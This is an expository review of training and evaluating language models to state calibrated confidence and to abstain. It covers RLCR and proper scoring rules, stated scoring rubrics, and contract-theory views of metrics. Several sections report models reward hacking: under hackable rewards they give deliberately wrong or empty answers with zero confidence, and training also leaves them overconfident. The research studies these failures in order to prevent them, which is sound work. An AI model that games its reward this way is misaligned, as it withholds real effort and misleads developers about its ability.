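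A model that is 30% sure of its answer earns 0.09 on average under RLCR if it states 30%, but −0.27 if it states 90%. "I don't know" counts as wrong, so a model that says it with 0% confidence earns 0. RLCR therefore still rewards guessing, but the model has to label its answer as a guess. Whoever uses the answer can discard it if 30% isn't good enough for their purpose.

The formula p² also gives the chance that two independent attempts are both right, so RLCR weights questions in the same way as all-k success with k = 2. Compared with accuracy, it gives less weight to questions the model solves less than half the time and more weight to the rest. The theorem guarantees that a better answer earns more, but RLCR gives only a weak incentive to improve on very hard questions.

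### RLCR compared with ordinary training

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to output its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both. For comparison, they also trained the model with ordinary RLVR. They trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems as well.

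They then tested each model on the kind of question it had trained on and on five or six other sets, which covered subjects such as trivia, science and common sense:

| Training questions | Model | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
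| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR on the training task, HotpotQA, and much better calibrated on every task. RLVR improved calibration on HotpotQA but worsened it on tasks the model hadn't trained on. After RLVR, the model stated close to 100% confidence for almost every answer, so its ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA is its error rate. Calibration improved there because accuracy rose toward the stated confidence. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed, so it didn't offset the higher confidence.

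The harm from RLVR outside the training task is less certain than the benefit from RLCR. In repeats with two other models, RLVR left ECE on other tasks almost unchanged, at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also asked for confidence in different ways. The untrained model stated it within its response, while the RLVR model had to complete a sentence added afterwards. When they gave the RLVR model the full RLCR instructions, its ECE on other tasks was 0.39, about the same as before training.

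The same test shows that RLCR's advantage comes mainly from the reward rather than the instructions. With the full instructions, the RLVR model still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, which cut its average response from 249 tokens to 113.

Developers could instead leave the reward unchanged and train a second model to judge the first one's answers. On HotpotQA this gave an ECE of 0.07, nearly as good as RLCR, and on mathematics the second model was better than plain RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones. But after HotpotQA training it did worse than RLCR on other tasks, and this approach requires running two large models.

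RLCR also had large calibration errors on individual tasks that its average results don't show. After HotpotQA training, the model's ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. At those accuracies, errors that large mean it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA. RLVR's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.09, but only because it answered with near-total confidence and happened to be right 91% of the time.

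### The accuracy lost after a warm-up

The RLCR model's analyses of its own uncertainty on mathematics were generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first trained a model to imitate 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied RLCR. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

When the researchers read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. They had at first suspected that the model had forgotten what it knew. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this mismatch raised accuracy to 49.8%.

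The model seems to have learned this habit from a choice the researchers made for convenience. They kept only problems with numerical answers, because an automatic checker can grade those reliably, and the model went on writing numbers where they made no sense. The models trained on the same problems without a warm-up didn't show the habit, so the choice of problems can't be the only cause.

### Conditions that rule out deliberate errors

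Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a pair of rewards non-hackable if honest confidence is optimal and a better answer never earns less. For rewards that change smoothly, they proved that this is true exactly when three conditions hold:

1. c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0 at every confidence c.
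2. f never falls as c rises, and g never rises.
3. f(0) ≥ g(0), so a right answer with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The equation makes the effects of a small change in stated confidence cancel out at the honest value. Together with the requirement that f doesn't fall and g doesn't rise, it is equivalent to properness. The comparison at zero confidence rules out deliberate errors. For an honest model, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right at the rate f(c) − g(c). If that difference isn't negative at zero, it can't become negative at higher confidence, because f never falls and g never rises.

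This makes a proposed reward easy to check. The Brier score alone gives f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0, so it fails. RLCR gives 0 for both and just passes. If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score to emphasize calibration, f(0) falls to −1 and the reward fails. Plain accuracy passes, with f = 1 and g = 0, but it gives the model no reason to state one confidence rather than another.

The theorem also connects RLCR to benchmarks with error penalties. Suppose a designer combines Kalai and colleagues' scoring, with its penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error, over all thresholds and gives each a weight w(t). A model with confidence c answers only where t is below c, so the total rewards are

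f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt

Both are 0 at c = 0, so the pair is safe for any continuous, nonnegative weights that keep the first integral finite. Stating 0% amounts to abstaining at every threshold, so a model gains nothing by pairing 0% with a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues also proved the converse, that every smooth non-hackable reward is a weighted combination of this kind plus a fixed amount for right answers and a fixed amount for wrong ones, with the amount for right answers at least as large. RLCR is the case w(t) = 2(1 − t).

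### Deliberate errors in training

An incentive to give wrong answers matters only if the model learns to act on it during training. Damani and colleagues tested whether a model would do so on a toy task, in which it sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next. The prompt allowed it to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When the reward was correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was 0. It made real predictions and got 34.4% right when the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score.

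They also continued training a model that RLVR had already trained on HotpotQA, this time with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to 0% because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the tokens of the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. Developers can therefore also prevent deliberate errors by keeping the calibration reward from changing the answer.

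Tan and colleagues looked for deliberate errors on more realistic tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with many different rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. These are the accuracies on the version with missing sources:

| Reward | No needed source missing | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
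| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two hackable rewards caused the largest relative drops in accuracy on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. With twice the Brier score, an honest answer earns less than a deliberately wrong one if its chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%, and accuracy fell further than with the doubled Brier score. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

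Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence is an honest abstention, and some users would prefer it to a guess. Rewarding correctness plus twice the Brier score in effect trains a model to answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and then to state how sure it is. Tan and colleagues note that such a reward may be the responsible choice when a wrong guess would spread falsehoods. The same reward is a defect if training is meant to make the model better at hard questions, because the model stops attempting them. A developer may not notice this if overall accuracy is still rising.

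The models didn't always follow the incentive. On BigMath, one of the mathematics sets, the model trained with twice the Brier score got 31.9% of the hard problems right, almost the same as the 32.3% for the model rewarded for correctness alone, although in theory it would have earned more reward by giving up on most of them. On DeepMath, a harder set, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. That drop was larger than the incentive alone would produce, since the model had presumably been fairly sure of some answers.

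Tan and colleagues do not establish when deliberate errors appear. This probably depends partly on whether the model ever happens to give up and state low confidence, because training can only reinforce what the model tries. A model is more likely to answer "Unknown" to a HotpotQA question with missing sources than to a mathematics problem. Once a model gives up on every attempt at a question, it can keep giving up, as Mohamadi and colleagues' model probably did with an error penalty of 20.

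The two groups also got different results with the logarithmic score on similar data. After training with it, Damani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model still answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and they saw no sign of deliberate errors. Their main test questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, so the test could have missed errors on harder questions, but Tan and colleagues' model did badly even when both were present. Tan and colleagues' model was also smaller, trained on more questions (about 32,000 compared with 20,000), and had a prompt telling it to maximize its score. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results.

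The logarithmic score can be made safe in practice. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about 0.19 and restricted stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%. Within that range, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, and accuracy stayed close to that achieved by rewarding correctness alone.

### How a choice among valid rewards affects confidence

Infinitely many rewards remain after ruling out those that encourage deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues arranged some of them on a spectrum according to which mistakes they penalize more. The Overconfidence rewards give extra weight to low thresholds, so they penalize overconfidence less. The Underconfidence rewards give more weight to high thresholds. A larger number in the name means a more extreme version. RLCR is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid, which weights all of Kalai and colleagues' thresholds equally,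 is at the underconfident end.

These are the results for the same 3-billion-parameter model on BigMath, in the order of the spectrum:

| Reward | Accuracy | Average stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | +31.7 points |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 67.0% | +18.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 66.9% | +3.8 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 67.2% | +1.5 |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 66.8% | +2.4 |
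| Underconfidence-1 | 66.7% | +1.9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 67.7% | −4.2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8% | +0.5 |

Accuracy hardly varied, but stated confidence did, broadly in the predicted direction. The order didn't match the prediction exactly, since the hybrid should have produced the least confident model, and differences of one or two points may be noise. A developer who wants honest confidence could defend any of the rewards below the first row, because all of them are strictly proper and non-hackable. The choice among them is arbitrary in that sense, but it still changed the models' stated confidence.

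Overconfidence-1000 shows that a proper reward can still give a model little incentive to state its confidence honestly. Only an honest report maximizes expected reward, but a model with a 70% chance of being right loses only 0.004 in expected reward by stating 90%, about a tenth of what it loses under RLCR. This weak incentive is probably why the model was still overconfident by 18 points after 500 training steps.

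The trend was similar on the other datasets and with two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results.

A non-hackable reward doesn't always preserve accuracy either. On the easier DeepMath problems, the model trained with the hybrid got 33.1% right, compared with 53.1% for correctness alone and 51.1% for RLCR. The hybrid gives even less weight than RLCR to questions the model usually gets wrong, which may have slowed learning. Its penalty for confident errors is also unbounded, so a few such errors could have disrupted training.

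How training turns rewards into updates can also affect confidence. Both groups removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Tan and colleagues did so because Bereket and Leskovec had found that the division biases confidence. A proper reward could therefore still produce an overconfident model if developers keep the division.

### Short answers and automatic graders

All these experiments used models with at most about eight billion parameters and questions with short answers that a program could grade. Larger models may be better at judging what they know, but they may also be better at finding a flaw in the reward.

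The grader determines what the stated confidence means. For a HotpotQA question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Exact match marks that answer wrong, though many people would call it at least partly right. A model trained this way learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, which is the same as whether the answer is true only if the grader makes no mistakes. Tan and colleagues instead graded answers by how many words they shared with the reference, using a cutoff of 0.7. That cutoff was also arbitrary, and moving it would change which confidence counts as honest.

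Longer answers are harder, because a single confidence number can't show which of ten claims is doubtful. Puri and colleagues partly addressed this by extending RLCR to responses that list several answers, each with its own confidence. On the medical diagnosis task, their model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses among three answers, compared with 0.79 when the reward covered only correctness. Their reward gives a full point for each correct answer but averages the Brier penalties over the three answers, so each penalty has a weight of only a third, well within the safe range. The method still needs a reference list to check each answer against, which a paragraph of advice usually doesn't have.

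When a model's sources don't contain the answer to a question, it is also unclear whether the model should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with almost no confidence, as Tan and colleagues point out. Designers have to decide whether "not enough information" counts as a right answer before they can use the reward to teach either response.

RLCR's results on new tasks show that the habit of stating realistic confidence levels carries over to other subjects, at least in part. But the researchers asked the model to state its confidence in every test, so the results don't show whether it would express doubt in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for a number.

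## Telling the model how it will be scored

A hidden error penalty can reward only one level of caution. If a benchmark deducts a point for each error, it favors a model that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure, whether the question is about film trivia or the dose of a drug. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

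### The wording of the rule

A short note after the question gives the scoring rule. For a threshold of 75%, the note begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. The note for measuring plain accuracy is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

The 75% rule creates the same incentives as an error penalty of 3, and thresholds of 50% and 90% match penalties of 1 and 9.

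Kalai and colleagues mostly used credit for abstaining because the incentive is easier to see. Penalties for wrong answers are also easier to set incorrectly. According to Moon, the sample wording in the 2025 preprint paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but a penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 67%.

### Four models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using the consistency check that makes a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the score without the check and then with it:

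| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

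The check lowered accuracy for every model when the scoring rule wasn't stated, but when it was, the check raised every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

The accuracy gain comes partly from how the researchers set up the test. When the rule said never to abstain, they replaced the check with a version that picks the better of two answers. That version can't lose points by abstaining, and it gets a second attempt at each question. The net score was also higher for the original check without a stated rule. Stating the rule is useful mainly because the model can then favor either accuracy or caution on request, so a team no longer has to choose between them.

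The models changed their behavior when given the scoring rule. Even without the check, Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the rule included an instruction to guess. In all but one case, the models also abstained more as the threshold rose.

They still answered too often. Without the check, these were their scores at the two higher thresholds, on the scale where a model that always abstains gets 0:

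| Model | 75% threshold (penalty 3) | 90% threshold (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

A model can follow the 90% rule exactly and still get a negative score. If it is 95% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will answer as the rule requires but lose an average of 2 points per answer because it is overconfident.

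### Abstaining more without following the threshold

In a study from November 2026, Moon tried to separate these possibilities. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints of 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three training stages of each of four fully open model families. Moon gave them factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule at different thresholds. Half the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

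These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Someone who tested only the 75% rule with the extra line would see very cautious models and might conclude that they were following the rule.

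Abstention had little room to rise above 93%. But four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and the higher threshold still raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A flat abstention rate could also be compliant if a model believes almost all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right. The released version of OLMo 3 abstained on nearly everything, and its best guesses on most of these questions were wrong. But with better use of their own confidence, the checkpoints could have answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold and gotten 71% of those right.

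The results without the extra line are harder to justify, because a model whose confidence in an answer stays the same shouldn't abstain at a threshold of 50% and then answer at 90%. Averaged over the checkpoints, 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal across five thresholds, and for the released OLMo 3 the share was 40%. Some reversals may occur because stating a threshold changes the model's confidence.

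Rewording the same 75% rule had a larger effect than changing the threshold. One paraphrase led to 35% abstention and another to 10%. Asking the model, without giving a number, to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer led to 55% abstention.

### Decisions when the probability is given

A model might fail to follow the rule because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right. To check this, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

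Moon's measure of how well decisions follow the threshold is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores it. The average was 0.037, which is very low even for a strict measure. A model with the right thresholds but a gradual change between answering and abstaining could score only 0.22. Some checkpoints also gave their own confidence about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, which makes their results harder to interpret.

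The checkpoints did better when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question and didn't include a real answer. Their average score rose to 0.182. The Tulu 3 checkpoints scored 0.30 to 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 on real questions.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a similar gap in six commercial models from 2024. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions, but refused 93% to 99% of the time when the same payoffs were presented as a pure gamble.

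The models could evidently work out the best choice, but often didn't while also answering a question. Splitting the task into separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision helped when the penalty for errors was large. With a penalty of 8, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. When the penalty was small, the same method slightly lowered the models' average scores, because they refused questions that were worth a guess.

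### Partial compliance in larger models

Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, but not always by the right amount. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. They estimated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the options, then adjusted these estimates to match its accuracy on other questions.

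Abstention rose with the threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both numbers in percent. A fully compliant model would have a threshold equal to its confidence. GPT-4o's was about 46% when it was 80% confident, so it abstained far too readily. At a stated threshold of 10%, it abstained on 47% of the questions, although even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. The prompt may have contributed, because it described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more attractive than giving up.

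The multiplier on confidence, which should be 1, was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma barely abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain most at the 100% threshold. Gemma's result therefore comes from a favorable wording and might differ with another.

These models do use their confidence when they decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity along a direction associated with confidence, and its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. But the models lack a reliable way to adjust their confidence cutoff when somebody states a new one.

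Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded much less. They stated error penalties from 0.1 to 100 in prompts for ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the models abstained at nearly the same rate throughout. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding had almost no effect. The models had to work out the confidence threshold from the penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues stated it directly. That could explain part of the difference, although Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance with stated penalties and stated thresholds in a small test.

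Models may also respond to one part of the rule and ignore another. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the stated payoffs for GPT-5 mini on PopQA questions. After each abstention, they made the model guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The thresholds below follow from the payoffs:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
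|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Always abstain | 78% | 32% |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 100 should have made the model abstain on almost everything, but it had almost no effect. A large reward for abstaining had a clear effect, but the model still gave most of its right answers even when abstaining would have earned 40 times as much. In both cases it withheld far more wrong answers than right ones, so its abstentions were informative even though it wasn't maximizing its score.

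### Training a model to follow the threshold

These tests used models as their developers had released them, and probably few had been trained with open rubrics. Moon therefore fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold, which was 50% in some examples and 90% in others.

The model then answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold, 4% at 60% and 1% at 75%. But at 30%, a threshold training hadn't covered, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 50%. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 90%.

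Training on four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never reversed a decision in the wrong direction. It also scored better than always abstaining would have at two thresholds it hadn't seen, 40% and 60%. But it failed a test Moon had set in advance, which compared its decisions with the rule used to make its training examples. The line asking for brevity again made it answer 93% of the questions. This was a single run with 50% more training examples, so the improvement may not come only from the extra thresholds.

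The same method with two thresholds did better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score at the unseen 75% threshold from −0.054 to 0.088. That was also a single run, but it suggests the difficulty varies between models.

Reinforcement learning hasn't yet solved the problem either. Moon cites a 2025 study led by Jiayun Wu in which decisions remained insensitive to the threshold in the prompt. In the Reinforced Hesitation work, a single model trained with different stated penalties responded weakly to them, while separate models, each trained at one penalty, learned clearly different habits. At least in these experiments, changing the reward changed a model's caution more reliably than training it to respond to a stated rule.

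### A threshold outside the model

Developers can also apply the threshold themselves. In Moon's version, the model always gives its best guess. Developers then ask it in a second prompt whether that answer is true, and a program reads the probability the model assigns to "True". The program uses questions with known answers to convert this probability into an estimated chance that the answer is right, and shows the answer only if the estimate is above the threshold.

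Raising the threshold can never make this system answer more questions. The table compares it with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. The gains are points above always abstaining, on the scale with credit for abstaining:

| Threshold | Answered, own decision | Answered, external | Gain, own decision | Gain, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
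| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 50%. The difference at 75% was too small to distinguish from noise, and both methods were close to always abstaining at 90%.

These results depend on fitting the conversion on suitable questions. Moon fitted it on questions from the same test set, leaving out each question's own answer. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining, and 0.071 below the models' own decisions. PopQA has many questions about obscure subjects, so the same level of confidence probably means a lower chance of being right. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still beat the models' own decisions at the 50% threshold.

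Wang and colleagues applied thresholds directly to the confidence that their ten models stated. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved every model's score, but the models were so overconfident that all ten still scored worse than if they had always abstained. An external threshold corrects only the decision rule, so the result still depends on the model's stated confidence. Training models to state their confidence honestly should therefore help, provided the honesty carries over to new kinds of question.

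### When nobody states the stakes

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers a question. A model could follow every open rubric and still invent facts in ordinary conversation, where there is no rubric.

Open rubrics could still help indirectly. They let a model that is cautious by default do well on accuracy tests, because testers can tell it to guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. A company would then have less reason to train caution out of its model, and a business that uses the model could state a threshold once, in its standing instructions. This would remove a pressure to guess, but it wouldn't push models toward good judgment. To encourage good judgment, Kalai and colleagues suggest tests that don't state the scoring rule and that score errors by the harm they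 would do in context, though they note that harm is hard to assess.

The more serious problem may be that models learn the wording of the rule rather than the rule itself. If benchmarks all use the same sentence, developers can train on it, and the model may learn to abstain when it sees that sentence. Such a habit can be fragile. In the fine-tuned OLMo 3, a harmless request for brevity nearly eliminated it. An open rubric would then add another arbitrary choice for models to absorb, the wording of the rule.

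### What a test of compliance should report

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond consistently to the threshold, and which questions it answers. Interpreting the abstention rate requires two comparison prompts, one with no scoring rule and one that names the abstention reply but gives no threshold. Checking consistency requires asking the same questions at several thresholds to detect reversals. Assessing which questions the model answers requires forcing a guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, to see whether the model withheld mostly wrong answers.

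It would also help to report the confidence at which a model switches from abstaining to answering. In a compliant model, that confidence should rise by 10 points when the stated threshold rises by 10 points, even with thresholds and wordings the developers never used in training. Scores for always abstaining and for an external threshold would show how much of a poor result comes from bad decisions about when to answer and how much from missing knowledge.

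Evaluations should also state how graders recognize an abstention. Without the "I abstain" line, many of the replies that Moon's main grader counted as abstentions had no explicit abstention in their first sentence. A simpler grader that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families, and changed the results of two of Moon's comparisons between decisions and confidence.

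## What contract theory and mechanism design say about metrics

Economists have long studied people whose pay depends on imperfect measures of their work. Contract theory covers how to pay someone whose effort nobody can observe directly, and mechanism design covers how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. Both fields have results on cutoffs, omitted goals, contests and decisions that depend on a report, many of which apply to evaluation metrics.

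### A metric as a pay scheme

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard model, in which a principal wants something done and an agent does it. The principal first offers a contract that sets a payment for each possible outcome. The agent then picks an action, which costs the agent something and makes some outcomes more likely than others. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, and pays what the contract sets for that outcome.

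A metric is like the contract, with points instead of money. The principal is whoever wants a useful model, and the outcome is the model's outputs on the test. The agent can be any of three things:

| Agent | What it can change | How well the analogy fits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data, methods, choice of model to release | Well, because people know the rule and decide how to respond |
| Training process | The model's parameters | Partly, because it raises the reward but makes no decisions |
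| Finished model | Its answer to a prompt that states the rule | Only as far as the model responds to the rule |

Results about which behavior earns the highest score carry over to model training, although training may never reach that behavior, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces occasionally. Results that depend on a worker's dislike of effort don't carry over, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training, doesn't choose how hard to work. A worker's aversion to risk and option of taking another job have no counterpart in gradient descent either.

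In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) model an agent that knows its chance of success and decides what to report. They use this analogy as a convenient description of what training rewards, not as a claim about what a language model is thinking.

Unlike payments, points also cost a principal nothing, so the large part of contract theory that deals with getting good work cheaply matters less for metrics.

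### Why a target draws effort to cases near it

Suppose a salesperson gets a $1,000 bonus for making 100 sales in a month. On the last day, one more sale is worth $1,000 to someone with 99 sales and nothing to someone with 60 or 120. Someone with 60 or 120 would do better to delay the sale and count it toward next month's target. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls this kind of gaming common. If the salesperson instead earns $10 per sale, the total so far doesn't change what another sale is worth.

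*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) proves that a linear contract can be optimal. In a simple version of their model, the agent sees its results so far, chooses how hard to work in the next period, and then makes either one sale or none. Its aversion to risk doesn't depend on how much it has earned. The best contract pays a fixed amount plus the same bonus for every sale, so total pay is a linear function of total sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which allow it to exploit a more complicated rule.

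A cutoff can look much better in a model where the agent acts only once. Holmström describes an example by James Mirrlees in which output equals effort plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The principal pays a fixed wage but punishes the agent severely if output is extremely low. Such low output is overwhelming evidence of low effort, so the threat keeps the agent working, and an agent who works hard is almost never punished. In theory, this scheme can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result. It performs poorly once the agent can learn something before choosing how hard to work.

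AI developers can usually see their progress. If a coding benchmark gives credit only when a program passes every test, a team can find the tasks its model nearly solves and work on those. Overall accuracy is linear in the number of tasks solved, but each task still has its own cutoff.

### School tests with a pass mark

School accountability systems provide a measured human example. Suppose a school's rating depends on the share of students who score at least 60, and an extra hour of help raises a student's expected score by 3 points. If actual scores vary around the expected score with a standard deviation of 5, the hour has these effects:

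| Expected score before help | Gain in expected score | Gain in chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 points | Almost 0 |
| 58 | 3 points | 23 percentage points |
| 75 | 3 points | 0.1 percentage points |

A school that wants a better rating should spend the hour on the student at 58. If the rating used average scores, the school would have no reason to prefer one student to another.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found this pattern in Chicago. The city introduced its own test-based accountability system in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act took effect there in 2002. After each reform, reading and mathematics scores rose among students in the middle of the range. The weakest students did no better, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The study compared students tested before and after the reforms, so other changes in the schools could have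 contributed, but few of those would be likely to help mainly the students in the middle.

Averages would remove the cutoff but still depend on the test's scale, since a gain from 40 to 43 may take more or less teaching than one from 75 to 78. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposed comparing each student with others who began the year at a similar level, and paying teachers based on how many of those comparison students their own students outperform. Every student has someone to overtake, so helping any of them can raise the teacher's pay. The scheme uses only the order of the scores, so schools can also use a completely new test each year, which makes it harder to teach to a particular test.

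Holmström notes that comparing colleagues with one another can discourage them from helping each other or encourage them to collude. A similar method for AI benchmarks could compare models' partial solutions to each task, which would give credit for progress on tasks that no model completes. It would need a reliable way to rank those partial solutions.

### Linear pay when the agent has unknown options

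Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on a particular model of risk and timing. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) gives a different argument that seems closer to the problem of training a model that may find strategies nobody expected.

Carroll assumes that the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have any number of others. The principal and the agent each care only about their own average payoff, and the agent's pay can never be negative. The principal judges each contract by the lowest average payoff it could give the principal, whatever other actions the agent has. Carroll proved that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

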